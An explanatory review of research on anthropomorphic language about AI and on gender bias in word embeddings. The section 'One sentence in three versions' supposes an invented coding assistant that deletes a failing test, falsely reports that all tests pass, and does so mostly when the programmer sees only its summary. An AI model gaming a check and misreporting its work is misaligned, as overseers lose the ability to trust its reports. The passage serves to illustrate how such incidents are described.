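- Human wording or design leads people to attribute a mind to the system.
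- People who attribute a mind to it trust it more and rely on it more.
- Some of this trust is misplaced, and misplaced trust does harm.

These are claims about how people behave, so experiments can test them. If any of them is false, the argument fails. The evidence about wording is quite different from the evidence about design.

### From human words to attributed minds

In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of wording on 815 people in the United States. Most read seven or eight pages of articles about either language models or recommendation systems, in one of two versions. Where one version said that nobody fully understands "how they think and make the decisions they do", the other said "the mechanisms behind them".

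Before and after reading, participants ranked the user, the developer and the AI system by their responsibility when AI causes harm. They also answered questions about whether humans might lose control of AI, whether it will replace workers, whether safety testing works and whether AI is good for society. Which version they read made no substantial difference to their answers, and the statistical analysis favoured either no effect or a small one. Another 97 participants read articles warning of catastrophe instead, and their views did shift substantially, so the method could detect a change. The lack of a substantial difference between the versions counts against a common worry that human terms lead readers to blame the machine instead of the company.

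In *Theory of Mind about Large Language Models*, Stone (2025) directly asked 529 people whether AI systems have minds, which Hou and colleagues did not do. Participants rated ChatGPT above infants, animals and robots for thinking, but below everything except robots for experience. Reading a news story that used human metaphors rather than computational ones had no effect on these ratings.

A more explicit message does have an effect. Chen, Dharmasiri and colleagues (2025), in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, randomly assigned 470 people to watch either a video under five minutes long or no video. Each video gave the same account of how language models learn, but presented the models as machines, tools or companions. Participants then rated language models on 40 capacities, such as remembering things and feeling tired, from 1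 to 7.

The average rating was 2.76 after the companion video and 2.40 in the other groups. Ratings of emotional capacities rose from 1.62 to 2.15 and cognitive capacities from 4.47 to 5.00, while ratings of bodily capacities hardly changed. The difference remained when Chen and colleagues left out the five capacities mentioned in the video, and it reappeared in a new sample nine months later.

The companion video told viewers that a language model could be a social partner with its own intentions, whereas Hou and Stone changed only the wording of articles that made other points. The three studies suggest that people respond to being told what a system is, but that verbs like "think" have little measurable effect in one sitting. Years of reading such verbs might have a larger effect, which none of these experiments could detect.

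Design also makes a modest difference. *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception* (2026) compared eight chatbot designs that varied the photograph, name and writing style. The design explained only 1.6% of the variation in how human-like people found the chatbot, and most of the effect came from the writing style. A chatbot that wrote like a person was rated about 0.4 standard deviations more human-like than one that wrote like a machine but had a human name and photograph.

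In *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025) had 2,400 people in six countries talk to versions of a chatbot built on GPT-4o. Some versions had a human name, an informal tone and varying response times. Some were warm and asked friendly follow-up questions. Combining the two sets of changes raised the "humanlike" rating by 0.39 points on a five-point scale, about the sum of their separate effects, but had no significant effect on how intelligent, competent or conscious people thought the chatbot was.

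In an earlier study of 1,100 people in ten countries, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues asked participants to explain in their own words what had or hadn't seemed human about a chatbot. About 32% mentioned the flow of the conversation and 22% the speed of the replies, but fewer than 0.5% mentioned consciousness. Yet 75% had rated the chatbot as conscious when a survey question asked about it. Surveys that supply the word "conscious" may therefore exaggerate how much people think about machine consciousness when they chat.

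### From attributed minds to reliance

The second step is surprisingly weak because different mental states seem to affect trust in opposite directions. In *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025) gave 410 people in the United States a quiz about which of two countries had the larger or smaller population. After each answer, participants saw what ChatGPT had supposedly chosen and could change their answer. The advice came from people who had taken the quiz earlier, and it was right about 62% of the time, roughly as often as the participants were. Participants also rated ChatGPT's capacity for consciousness and for 20 other mental states, on scales from 1 to 100.

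When the advice conflicted with their answer, participants switched 58% of the time. Those who attributed more intelligence to ChatGPT, such as memory, knowledge and reasoning, switched more often, by roughly 3 percentage points for each 10-point increase in their rating. But those who attributed more experience to it, such as happiness or fear, switched slightly less often. The data were about 50 times more probable if attributing consciousness to ChatGPT had no correlation with taking advice than if it had a positive one.

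Participants who attributed more consciousness to ChatGPT reported trusting its advice more in general (a correlation of 0.25, where 1 would be a perfect match), but this greater trust didn't show in their decisions. Studies that only ask people how much they trust a chatbot may therefore find an effect that doesn't appear in people's behaviour. The participants were much more sceptical about ChatGPT's consciousness than those in the study by Schimmelpfennig and colleagues. About 43% chose the lowest rating for consciousness, and the median rating was 6 out of 100.

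Colombatto and colleagues measured these attributions without changing them, so the correlations may not be causal. Someone who already finds ChatGPT useful may call it intelligent for that reason. It is sensible to take more advice from a system one thinks is intelligent, and this is a problem only if the system is less capable than it seems. Population figures are also an unemotional subject, and Colombatto and colleagues suggest that the capacity for emotion may matter more when people want advice about a relationship or their mental health.

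Chen and colleagues' second experiment is a better causal test. In it, 604 people watched one of the same videos or none, then answered eight hard factual questions with help from an invented language model called Theta. The companion video again led people to attribute more mental capacities to language models. However, participants agreed with Theta's answers 74–77% of the time whichever video they had watched, so attributing more mental capacities to language models did not make them rely on Theta more.

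The machine video did help in one way, by making people less likely to agree with Theta's self-contradictory answers. In one such answer, people could dive at the sunken city of Port Royal, but diving there was also completely banned. People who had watched the machine video agreed with such answers 57% of the time, compared with 62% across all the groups. This is some support for mechanical descriptions, at least when they explain how a model works.

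Calling a model a tool may not make people more cautious, perhaps because they expect tools to work. In the first experiment, people who watched the tool video rated their trust in a model's output at 4.77 out of 7, compared with 4.31 for those who watched the companion video. The group that watched no video was in between.

Schimmelpfennig and colleagues also found no universal effect of human-like design on trust, which they measured with a questionnaire and a game played for money. A design that raised trust in one country could lower it in another.

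### Harms and benefits of human-like design

Most of the evidence of harm comes from companion apps, which people use for friendship, romance or emotional support. *Tool or Companion?* reviews reports of emotional dependence, worsening psychiatric symptoms and self-harm among users of conversational AI. It attributes these partly to designs that evoke warmth and personality, and partly to chatbots that agree too readily with users' beliefs. Such reports show that some people come to harm, but not how many, or how they would have fared without a chatbot.

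*From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) describes how dependence can develop. Participants told a chatbot about their problems, received sympathy, and came back for more. Emotional dependence occurred together with harm to the relationship 25 times, the third-highest count. One participant felt sad about venting to an AI "because it feels like I have no one else". The cause is hard to establish, though, because loneliness may have led this person to the chatbot in the first place.

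There is also evidence of benefits. *Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, a review of the research, describes a randomised trial in which symptoms of depression or anxiety improved in the short term among users of Woebot, a therapy chatbot, and experiments in which AI companions reduced loneliness, apparently because people felt heard. Critics worry about this feeling, but a design that removed it might also remove the benefit.

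*Anthropomorphic Behaviors of AI* (Karami, Lutz and colleagues, 2026) summarises the benefits and risks of human-like systems that Peter and colleagues listed in 2025. They can feel more natural, build rapport, encourage people to take part, make technology accessible to those who struggle with it, and provide comfort and motivation. But people may misread human-like behaviour, disclose sensitive information, become dependent, or fall for emotional manipulation that serves a company's commercial interests. The systems can also repeat human stereotypes.

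Many of these benefits and harms come from the same effect in different circumstances. Rapport helps a patient tell a health chatbot about an embarrassing symptom, but it also helps an advertiser find out about it. Listing the effects can't show whether human-like design is good or bad overall, which probably depends on the product.

*Humanizing Machines* proposes that designers adjust how human-like a system seems to match what it can do. This is a good rule for a chatbot that gives tax advice, because a confident human manner shouldn't suggest more expertise than the system has. It is less helpful for companion apps, because a chatbot that is excellent at warm conversation could follow the rule and its users could still become dependent on it.

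The argument from consequences is therefore much stronger against some companion products than against a newspaper's use of the verb "think". People have long, personal exchanges with these products and may return to them every day. Evidence that these products cause harm is only weak evidence about the effects of vocabulary, because a company could describe its companion app in purely mechanical terms and still design it to keep lonely people talking.

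### Human terms in research papers

Researchers know more than most users about how models work, but human terms might mislead them in another way, by influencing which experiments they think of. In *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research* (2025), Lujain Ibrahim and Myra Cheng analysed hundreds of thousands of research articles and found that human terms were common in work on language models and becoming more so. They accept that the terms are often useful, but they think five assumptions behind them limit research at every stage from training a model to using it.

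One of the assumptions is that a model has to reason in natural language, as a person might think aloud. Jonas Geiping and colleagues instead built a model that can repeat its internal calculations many times before it outputs a word, so it does extra work without producing any text. Researchers who took "thinking" to mean an inner monologue might not have tried this.

Another assumption is that tests written for people are suitable for models. A bar exam is a reasonable test of a future lawyer partly because anyone who can pass it can also read a calendar and remember a client's name. A model could pass the exam without having these abilities. The alternative is to design tests around how models succeed and fail.

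Human terms are hard to count because "attention", "memory" and "learning" all have technical meanings in the field. Shardlow, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Learn, Achieve, Predict, Propose, Forget, Suffer*, trained a system to detect anthropomorphic wording. It scored only 0.564 out of 1 on a measure that combines the share of cases it found with the share of its finds that were correct. Any precise figure for the growth of human terms depends on which words researchers count.

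Human terms could also have become more common because models now do more things that these words obviously describe, such as answering questions and writing plans. To show that vocabulary narrows research, a study would have to compare the ideas of researchers who use different terms. The examples from Ibrahim and Cheng are still valuable without such a study, because each alternative can be judged on its results.

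### Judging a model by human standards

Refusing to use human terms also has risks. In *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) argue that researchers who try hard to avoid anthropomorphism often make the opposite error of applying human standards to a model without justification and dismissing abilities that differ from human ones.

Millière and Rathkopf distinguish performance, which is how well a system does on a task, from competence, which is its capacity to do the task under ideal conditions. A student may perform well without competence by cheating, or perform badly despite competence because of panic. Researchers often consider the first possibility when a language model succeeds but overlook the second when it fails. They call this mistake *auxiliary oversight*, because researchers miss that something other than the ability under test caused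 the failure.

For example, an experimenter can test a model's grammar by asking whether "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied" is the better English sentence. Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank compared this method with measuring the probability the model gives each sentence, and the probabilities often showed better grammar than the answers did. To answer the question, the model must judge grammar as well as follow it. Many people who speak their own language perfectly would also struggle to explain its rules.

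Comparisons between models and people can be unfair when only the people are prepared for the task. One study tested whether people and models could match verbs to distant subjects in sentences with clauses nested inside other clauses, and people did better. But the people had received instructions, training and feedback that the models had not. When Andrew Lampinen put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than the people had faced.

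The amount of computation a model is allowed also affects what researchers conclude about it. Geiping and colleagues' model had to fill the gap in a short passage: someone who makes lamps by putting glow sticks in jars needs larger jars, because the ___ were too big. After a few rounds of computation the model favoured "jars", and after more rounds it favoured "glow sticks", the correct answer. A researcher who stopped it early would have concluded that it lacked common sense.

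Suppose a developer tests whether a model can find security flaws in software, gives it only a short time to reason, and records that it can't. A user who later gives it a hundred times as long may discover that it can. Treating the failed test as proof of inability would hide this safety risk, and so would a rule against saying that the model "knows how" to find such flaws.

The second bias, *mechanistic chauvinism*, is to deny that a model has an ability because it works differently from a human brain. If a network learns a general method of addition that no person uses, it can still add. A table of memorised sums would not have that ability, because it would fail on any sum missing from the table. Millière and Rathkopf judge a method by how general and flexible it is.

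The obvious danger is that an enthusiast could claim that a model has any ability and blame its mistakes on the prompt. A dispute about analogies shows both this danger and a way to avoid it. Given that ABC changes to ABE, some language models could work out that MNO should change to MNQ, but they did worse when the experimenters shuffled the alphabet. Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Taylor Webb and colleagues replied that the models actually struggled to count positions in the unfamiliar alphabet.

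The reply is worth taking seriously because it can be tested. If counting is the obstacle, a model should succeed when it can run a small program to count for it, and if it doesn't, the reply is wrong. Anyone who claims that a hidden factor is masking an ability should be able to name the factor and predict what would happen without it. Millière and Rathkopf similarly want researchers to investigate each ability empirically, using human abilities as a guide to what to look for rather than as a definition of what counts.

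### One sentence in three versions

Suppose that a programmer asks an assistant to fix some software and run the tests. One test still fails, so the assistant deletes it and announces that all the tests pass. A report on this invented incident might contain any of these sentences:

- In human terms: "The assistant knew that its fix had failed and lied to the programmer."
- In mechanical terms: "The model generated the words 'all tests pass' after its input had included an error message."
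- In mixed terms: "The assistant deleted the failing test and reported that all tests passed, in 17 of 20 runs when the programmer could see only its summary, but in 1 of 20 when the programmer could see every change."

The human version is short and warns readers what to expect, so they will rightly check the assistant's next report more carefully. But one transcript can't show that the assistant "knew" or that it "lied". The assistant might have deleted the test because many programmers delete outdated tests, and nothing in the model may have represented the fix as a failure.

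The mechanical version is true and requires no assumptions about a mind. However, it would be equally true if the model had made a random slip, and it omits the deletion, which is the most alarming part. A reader couldn't tell from it whether to expect the same thing tomorrow, or that the assistant's behaviour might depend on who is watching.

The mixed version keeps ordinary verbs for what the assistant did and adds the evidence that would matter to anyone who suspects a lie. It is three times as long as the human version, and somebody has to run the assistant 40 times before writing it. It also leaves open whether the model represented the fix as a failure when it wrote its report. If researchers found that representation and showed that changing it changed the report, the word "knew" would be much easier to defend.

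## What word embeddings show about gender and professions

Word vectors are useful for studying whose beliefs a system's learned structure reflects, because the question of whether the system itself believes anything hardly arises. From 2016 onwards, several research groups measured how strongly the vectors for professions are associated with words for women or men, and compared the results with job statistics, people's judgements and psychological tests.

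Word vectors for some professions do lean toward one gender, and largely the same professions show this lean across different texts and training methods. Its origin is harder to establish, because at least three things can affect the text: who does a job (workforce fact), who people picture doing it (stereotype), and what writers bother to mention (writing habit).

### The gender direction

Subtracting the vector for "he" from the vector for "she" gives a semantic axis that runs from "he" to "she". What the two pronouns have in common cancels out. The cosine between this axis and the vector for a profession shows whether the embedding associates the profession more with "she" or with "he".

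Suppose, with invented numbers, that "she" is (2, 1, 2), "he" is (1, 2, 2), "nurse" is (6, 3, 2) and "engineer" is (2, 6, 3). Then

she − he = (1, −1, 0)

This vector has length √2, or about 1.41, and the two professions have length 7, so

cos(nurse, she − he) = (6 − 3) / (7 × 1.41) ≈ 0.30

cos(engineer, she − he) = (2 − 6) / (7 × 1.41) ≈ −0.40

"Nurse" is closer to "she" than to "he", while "engineer" is closer to "he". The cosine of "nurse" is 0.90 with "she" and 0.76 with "he". All three words are about people, so the closeness to "she" means little by itself. Only the difference between the two cosines, 0.14, suggests an association with gender.

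In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (2016), Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues applied this method to word2vec vectors of 300 numbers each, trained on Google News articles. The occupations furthest towards "she" were homemaker, nurse, receptionist, librarian and socialite. Those furthest towards "he" were maestro, skipper, protege, philosopher and captain. The researchers left out words such as "businesswoman", whose spelling specifies a gender.

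A single pair of words can be a poor guide to gender because words have other uses. "Man" is also an exclamation and a verb. Bolukbasi and colleagues therefore combined ten pairs, including daughter and son, into one gender direction. Across 327 occupations, the average cosine with this direction was 0.08, ignoring the sign. Two random directions in 300 dimensions would average about 0.05, so a typical profession leans only slightly toward one gender, but these leanings follow a pattern.

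To find out whether the pattern matches human stereotypes, Bolukbasi and colleagues had ten American crowd workers label each occupation as stereotypically female, male or neutral. Ranking the occupations by the workers' scores and by the vectors gave similar orders, with a correlation of 0.51. They asked about stereotypes in the workers' culture, partly because people may find these easier to discuss than their own biases. A worker could report the stereotype of the female receptionist accurately while thinking it was nonsense, so the correlation connects the vectors to stereotypes that people recognise but don't necessarily believe.

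Bolukbasi and colleagues also tested vectors trained with a different method, GloVe, on a large crawl of the web. The occupations ranked similarly in both sets, with a correlation of 0.81, so the pattern isn't specific to news articles or word2vec.

### The homemaker analogy

The best-known result in this field is the analogy in the title of the paper "Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?" A program takes the vector for "computer programmer", subtracts "man", adds "woman" and looks for the nearest word, which is "homemaker". The same arithmetic turns "king" into "queen" and completes "father is to doctor as mother is to" with "nurse".

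These programs have a rule that makes such answers look more damning than they are. With the invented vectors above,

engineer − he + she = (3, 5, 3)

The profession nearest to this vector is "engineer", with a cosine of 0.98, compared with 0.85 for "nurse". The natural reading is therefore that he is to engineer as she is to engineer. But analogy programs conventionally exclude the words in the question from the possible answers, so the program returns "nurse".

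Bolukbasi and colleagues explain in an appendix that the rule exists because the nearest word is so often the one the program started from. In *Fair is Better than Sensational: Man is to Doctor as Woman is to Doctor*, Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot (2019) argue that the way researchers implemented and used analogies has exaggerated some biases, which may not exist, and perhaps hidden others. They agree that embeddings contain human biases, and conclude only that analogies are probably the wrong tool for measuring them. The homemaker example is weak evidence because "homemaker" was the best answer left after the program had excluded the word it started from.

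Bolukbasi and colleagues used a different search in their larger analogy experiment. Their program looked for pairs of fairly similar words whose difference pointed in nearly the same direction as she − he, and ten crowd workers judged each of the top 150 pairs. At least half the workers rated 72 pairs as appropriate, such as queen and king, and 29 as stereotyped, such as nurse and surgeon or cupcakes and pizzas. This search also required the two words to differ, and it picked the most gendered pairs it could find in a vocabulary of 26,377 words. The 29 stereotyped pairs, 19% of the 150, are therefore weak evidence of how common stereotypes are in the rest of the vocabulary.

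### The Word Embedding Association Test

Psychologists often measure associations with the Implicit Association Test, in which a person sorts words as fast as possible by pressing one of two keys. In one round, one key is for male and career words, and the other is for female and family words. In another round, male words share a key with family words, and female words share a key with career words. Most people are slower in the second arrangement, which psychologists interpret as a sign that they associate men with careers and women with family.

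Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2016), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, designed a version for vectors, which uses cosines instead of reaction times. For a word w and two sets of words A and B, they define

s(w, A, B) = average cosine of w with the words in A − average cosine of w with the words in B

If A contains only "she" and B contains only "he", the invented vectors give s(nurse) = 0.90 − 0.76 = 0.14 and s(engineer) = 0.76 − 0.95 = −0.19. With one word in each set, this is equivalent to measuring along the gender direction. Caliskan and colleagues used eight words in each set, so their result depends less on the oddities of any one word.

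The test then compares two sets of target words, X and Y:

effect size = (average s in X − average s in Y) / standard deviation of s over all the words in X and Y

Suppose that X contains "nurse" (0.14) and "librarian" (0.10), and Y contains "engineer" (−0.19) and "captain" (−0.13). The averages are 0.12 and −0.16, and the standard deviation is 0.142, so the effect size is 0.28 / 0.142, or about 1.97, close to the maximum of 2 when X and Y have the same number of words. The effect size would be the same if every value of s were ten times smaller. A large effect size therefore means that the two sets hardly overlap, which can be true even if the differences in cosine are tiny.

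To check that a result isn't due to chance, the researchers compared it with the results from other groupings of the target words. Sixteen words can form two labelled groups of eight in 12,870 ways. If almost none of these produces as large a difference as the real grouping, chance is a poor explanation.

Caliskan and colleagues applied the test to GloVe vectors trained on 840 billion tokens of web text, and set the results beside those of earlier studies of people:

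| Association | Effect size in people | Effect size in word vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Men with career, women with family | 0.72 | 1.81 |
| Men with mathematics, women with arts | 0.82 | 1.06 |
| Men with science, women with arts | 1.47 | 1.24 |

All three associations have the same direction in people and in the vectors. Caliskan and colleagues warn that the sizes can't be compared, because the human figures describe variation between people and the vector figures describe variation between words. The 1.81 therefore doesn't show that the web is more than twice as sexist as the people who took the test.

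The same test found that the embeddings associated flowers with pleasant words more strongly than they did insects, and European-American names more strongly than African-American ones. The training procedure has no way to treat a harmless preference differently from a racial prejudice.

The choice of words can greatly change the result. Sutton, Lansdall-Welfare and Cristianini (2018), in *Biased Embeddings from Wild Data*, repeated several of the tests with longer word lists from a dictionary that psychologists use for text analysis. Male names were again closer to words about work, and female names to words about family. But when they replaced the original names, such as John and Amy, with much longer lists of baby names, the difference nearly disappeared. This may be partly because long lists include rare names, and a word that occurs in few sentences gets an unreliable vector. For similar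 reasons, researchers often discard rare words before they start.

Another objection, from *Can We Derive Explicit and Implicit Bias from Corpus?* (2019), is that the test's score mixes explicit and implicit bias. An essay claiming that women belong at home contributes to the same vectors as thousands of passing mentions of mothers in kitchens, although only the essay states an opinion. The word lists have been easy to reuse. *Are We Consistently Biased?* (2019) extended the original ten tests to other languages, and *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) gave large language models a word-sorting task with the same inspiration.

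### Comparison with job statistics

Caliskan and colleagues also measured how strongly the vectors for 50 occupations leaned towards female words, and compared the results with American labour statistics for 2015. The correlation with the percentage of women in each occupation was 0.90. A similar test on first names that both men and women have, such as Kelly and Jamie, found a correlation of 0.84 with the percentage of people with each name who were women in the 1990 census. The vectors therefore contain a good deal of accurate information about the world.

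Other comparisons found a looser fit. Sutton and colleagues compared official British statistics for 62 occupations with vectors trained on Wikipedia and news agency text, and found a correlation of 0.57. Garg, Schiebinger and colleagues (2018), in *Word embeddings quantify 100 years of gender and ethnic stereotypes*, used the Google News vectors and found a correlation of about 0.71. Squaring these correlations gives the share of the variation that a straight line accounts for, which is 50% for Garg and colleagues and 32% for Sutton and colleagues, compared with 81% for Caliskan and colleagues. The three studies differ in country, text, list of occupations and method of measurement, so we can't tell which difference matters most.

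Ambiguous words are one likely source of error. In Sutton and colleagues' results, "secretary" is among the most male occupations, probably because news reports often mention secretaries of state. "Nurse" is also a verb meaning to breastfeed, and a single vector covers both uses. Job titles of several words cause problems too. Caliskan and colleagues had vectors only for single words, so they had to shorten "chemical engineer" to "engineer".

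Even a correlation of 0.90 with workforce statistics wouldn't show that the vectors reflect facts rather than beliefs, because people's beliefs also reflect facts. People who have never seen a labour statistic know that most nurses are women. If writers wrote only from their stereotypes, and those stereotypes were fairly accurate, the vectors would still match the statistics.

### Facts and stereotypes in one regression

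The two explanations predict different results for professions whose image doesn't match their workforce. Suppose women make up half of each of two professions, but the public thinks of one as a man's job. If the vectors follow the workforce, the two professions should lean equally towards "he" or "she", but if they follow the stereotype, the "man's job" should lean further towards "he".

Garg and colleagues tested this using the crowd workers' scores from Bolukbasi and colleagues' study. In the preprint of their paper, Garg, Schiebinger and colleagues (2017) entered the stereotype scores and the workforce shares in one regression, which has the form

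lean of the vector = a + b × stereotype score + c × ln(p / (1 − p))

where p is the share of women in the occupation. The logarithm is 0 when p is one half, positive when most workers are women and negative when most are men. The coefficient b measures how the lean changes with the stereotype among occupations with the same workforce. The coefficient c measures how it changes with the workforce among occupations with the same stereotype.

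Taken separately, stereotype scores accounted for 66% of the variation in lean, and workforce shares for 41%. In the joint regression, the stereotype scores remained a significant predictor (p below 10⁻⁵) but the workforce shares did not (p above 0.2). If the workforce shares had no connection with the lean beyond what the stereotype scores capture, a coefficient at least this large would still occur by chance more than a fifth of the time.

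As another check, Garg and colleagues predicted each occupation's lean and its stereotype score from the gender makeup of its workforce alone. When an occupation's vector leaned further towards women than predicted, its stereotype usually did too. The correlation between the two sets of prediction errors was 0.65 in the preprint and 0.81 in the published version, which measured workforce shares differently.

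This is the best evidence that the vectors reflect people's picture of a profession more closely than its actual membership. However, it doesn't show that workforce facts are irrelevant, because the two predictors are themselves correlated. The preprint's figures imply a correlation of about 0.8 between stereotype scores and workforce shares. The stereotype scores in turn had a correlation of about 0.81 with the vectors. If the workforce were connected to the vectors only through stereotypes, its correlation with them would be about

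0.8 × 0.81 ≈ 0.65

The observed figure was 0.64. One would expect this if people see who does a job, form a picture of it and write accordingly. Similarly, rain floods fields by raising a river. If a regression already includes the river's level, adding rainfall may not improve the prediction, even though the rain caused the flood.

The result also has more ordinary explanations. When two predictors overlap, a regression gives more weight to the one measured with less error. The workforce figures covered one country, while Google News carries articles from several years and many places, so crowd workers' impressions may better summarise the working world those articles describe. The workers had also read English text all their lives, so the text may have shaped their judgements as well as reflecting them.

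The size of the correlation with stereotypes also depends on the list of occupations. Bolukbasi and colleagues found a correlation of 0.51 and Garg and colleagues found about 0.81, using the same crowd scores and the same Google News vectors. Garg and colleagues kept only the occupations that also had census data, and they measured gender lean by distance rather than by projection. Neither number is therefore a fixed property of English.

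### Why "male nurse" is a common phrase

People rarely write down what their readers already assume, a tendency called reporting bias. It affects how they write about professions as well as the colour of bananas. Bolukbasi and colleagues point out that "male nurse" is several times more frequent than "female nurse", and "female quarterback" many times more frequent than "male quarterback". Simply counting these pairs would suggest that nursing is more of a man's job than playing quarterback.

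Counts also don't show whom a gendered word refers to. *Sexist textbooks*, an analysis of 1,255 schoolbooks from 34 countries, counted how often gendered words and occupations occur in the same sentence. It would therefore count "he went to the doctor" as a link between men and doctors, although the sentence doesn't give the doctor's gender.

The vector for "nurse" nevertheless leans towards women. Word2vec gives two words similar vectors if they appear in similar contexts, even if they seldom appear together. A writer who calls someone a "male nurse" once may write "the nurse" and "she" in a hundred other sentences about other people. Those sentences put "nurse" among the same verbs, objects and names as "she" and "her", and they outweigh the single "male nurse". Bolukbasi and colleagues conclude that embeddings may overcome reporting bias in some cases.

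Other writing habits may not cancel out. Bolukbasi and colleagues cite a study of Wikipedia which found that articles about women more often emphasised their gender, their husbands and their husbands' jobs. An editor who adds a scientist's husband to her biography may not believe that women belong at home, but the addition still moves words for women closer to words for family. A writer who criticises a stereotype also has to repeat it, and a method based only on surrounding words will mostly fail to capture the disagreement.

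Lewis and Lupyan (2020) give an example in which the gender marking in a text does not reflect the opinion the text expresses. A Finnish article claiming that nursing is unsuitable for men would use a genderless word for "nurse", while a Spanish article encouraging men to become nurses would use gendered forms throughout because Spanish grammar requires them.

The regression by Garg and colleagues cannot separate writing habits from stereotypes because it does not include a measure of what writers choose to mention. Measuring this would require comparing texts with the people and events they describe, for example by checking which married scientists' biographies mention their spouses.

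### Vectors from 1910 to 1990

Garg and colleagues also used separate vectors for each decade from the 1910s to the 1990s, trained on American English texts and Google Books. In every decade, the gender lean of occupations correlated significantly with the share of women in them, though sometimes weakly, with that share accounting for as little as 12% of the variation.

On average, the embeddings associated occupations more with men than with women throughout the century, but the difference shrank from the 1950s to the 1990s as more women took up these occupations. Even occupations with equal numbers of men and women were associated more with men in each decade. Writers may have thought of work as something men do, or books may have mentioned working men more often than working women.

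The adjectives associated with women also changed, more between the 1960s and the 1970s than between any other two neighbouring decades. Garg and colleagues connect this with the women's movement. Words for competence, such as "intelligent" and "logical", slowly became more associated with women after 1960, at a rate that would make them equally associated with women and men a little after 2020. Words for physical appearance showed no significant change. The adjectives closest to women included "charming", "placid" and "delicate" in 1910, and "maternal", "caring" and "emotional" in 1990.

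Individual words are less reliable evidence than these broad trends. "Hysterical" was among the five adjectives most associated with women in 1920 and outside the top hundred by 1990, while "emotional" rose in the ranking, which fits the history of both words. But in the Google News vectors, "hysterical" is more strongly associated with women than "emotional" is, and Garg and colleagues warn against reading much into single rankings.

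The trends confirm that vectors change along with society, but they are a poor test of whether facts or beliefs drive the change, because women's share of many jobs, public attitudes and the choice of which books to publish all changed in the same decades. Comparing the vectors with old opinion surveys is a more direct test. In 1977 and 1990, psychologists had people rate how strongly they associated adjectives with men or women. The vectors for the matching decades agreed with the ratings more than expected by chance, but the ratings accounted for as little as about 10% of the variation.

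The vectors did better when compared with surveys of ethnic stereotypes. Students at Princeton University reported their stereotypes of Chinese people in 1933, and a later group did so in 1969. The changes between the two surveys accounted for 47% of the variation in how the vectors changed. No census measures how "superstitious" an ethnic group is, so here the vectors were tracking attitudes rather than the makeup of a workforce. However, the comparison relies on a short list of adjectives and the opinions of students at one university.

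### Twenty-five languages

If word vectors reflect the associations of a language's speakers, they should differ between languages in the same way the speakers do. Lewis and Lupyan tested this with Implicit Association Test results from about 657,000 people in 39 countries. For each of 25 languages, they measured how strongly the vectors associate men with careers and women with family, and compared this with the average test result in countries where the language is dominant.

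They first checked the method in English. People rated the gender of 4,671 words, and their ratings correlated at 0.63 with the gender lean of the words' vectors, which were trained on film and television subtitles. This check was broader than the ones on occupations because the list included many kinds of words.

Across languages, the correlation between the vectors and the speakers' implicit associations was 0.48 for vectors trained on Wikipedia and 0.50 for those trained on subtitles. With so few languages, these figures are imprecise, and the true correlation for Wikipedia could plausibly be anywhere from 0.11 to 0.74. But everyone took the test in English, which probably made differences between languages harder to detect.

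Lewis and Lupyan also compared British and American English, using 31 tests on subjects such as lawyers and politicians or winter and summer. When an association was stronger in the vectors for one country's English, it tended to be stronger in people from that country too. The correlation was only 0.3, but they had registered their prediction in advance.

The participants also stated how strongly they associated careers and family with men and women. These explicit answers had no reliable correlation with the vectors (−0.08 for subtitles and 0.34 for Wikipedia). Text therefore seems to match people's quick associations better than their considered answers. If so, it is more accurate to say that the model has absorbed human associations than human beliefs. But the evidence for this difference is weak, because the explicit measure was crude and 0.34 isn't far enough below 0.48 to rule out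 that the two correlations are equal. Critics of the Implicit Association Test also doubt that it predicts how people behave.

Caliskan and colleagues had suggested that people might acquire these associations by hearing and reading ordinary language. The correlation across languages fits this idea, but it fits equally well if speakers' attitudes shape what they write, or if something else affects both. Lewis and Lupyan looked for better evidence in features of a language that change slowly, regardless of what people are saying. Speakers of languages with more paired job titles, like "waiter" and "waitress", had stronger implicit associations, with a correlation of 0.57. Speakers of languages with grammatical gender, such as Spanish, did not have stronger associations than speakers of languages without it.

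The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, describes a study that did find more gender prejudice in grammatically gendered languages, even after allowing for differences in development and equality between countries. This is compatible with Lewis and Lupyan's result, because the study measured associations within the languages, while Lewis and Lupyan tested the speakers. Grammar may affect the vectors without affecting people, in which case the vectors partly measure something other than attitudes.

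*Gender stereotypes embedded in natural language* extended the comparison to 82 languages on Wikipedia and 75 in a crawl of the web. The stereotypes were stronger in richer and more individualistic countries. Lewis and Lupyan found a similar link with national income. They also found that countries whose film subtitles contained stronger stereotypes tended to have a smaller share of women among their science and engineering graduates (a correlation of −0.55). In Wikipedia text the correlation was only −0.19 and not statistically significant, so the result can evidently depend on the kind of text used.

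### Removing the gender direction

Search engines and programs that sort job applications used word vectors, so Bolukbasi and colleagues wanted to remove the stereotypes from them. Their method, which they called debiasing, subtracts the part of a word's vector that lies along the gender direction. With the invented vectors from earlier, this gives

nurse: (6, 3, 2) − 1.5 × (1, −1, 0) = (4.5, 4.5, 2)

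engineer: (2, 6, 3) + 2 × (1, −1, 0) = (4, 4, 3)

The debiasing method makes each profession equally close to "she" and "he". It leaves gender in words like "queen" and "father", whose definitions include it. It also adjusts pairs such as "grandmother" and "grandfather" so that a neutral word like "babysit" is equally close to both.

The method worked well by Bolukbasi and colleagues' own measure. The share of stereotyped pairs among the top 150 analogies fell from 19% to 6%, and the vectors did about as well as before on standard tests of word similarity. Sutton and colleagues tried a similar method on their British data, and the correlation with the workforce fell from 0.57 to a statistically insignificant 0.18.

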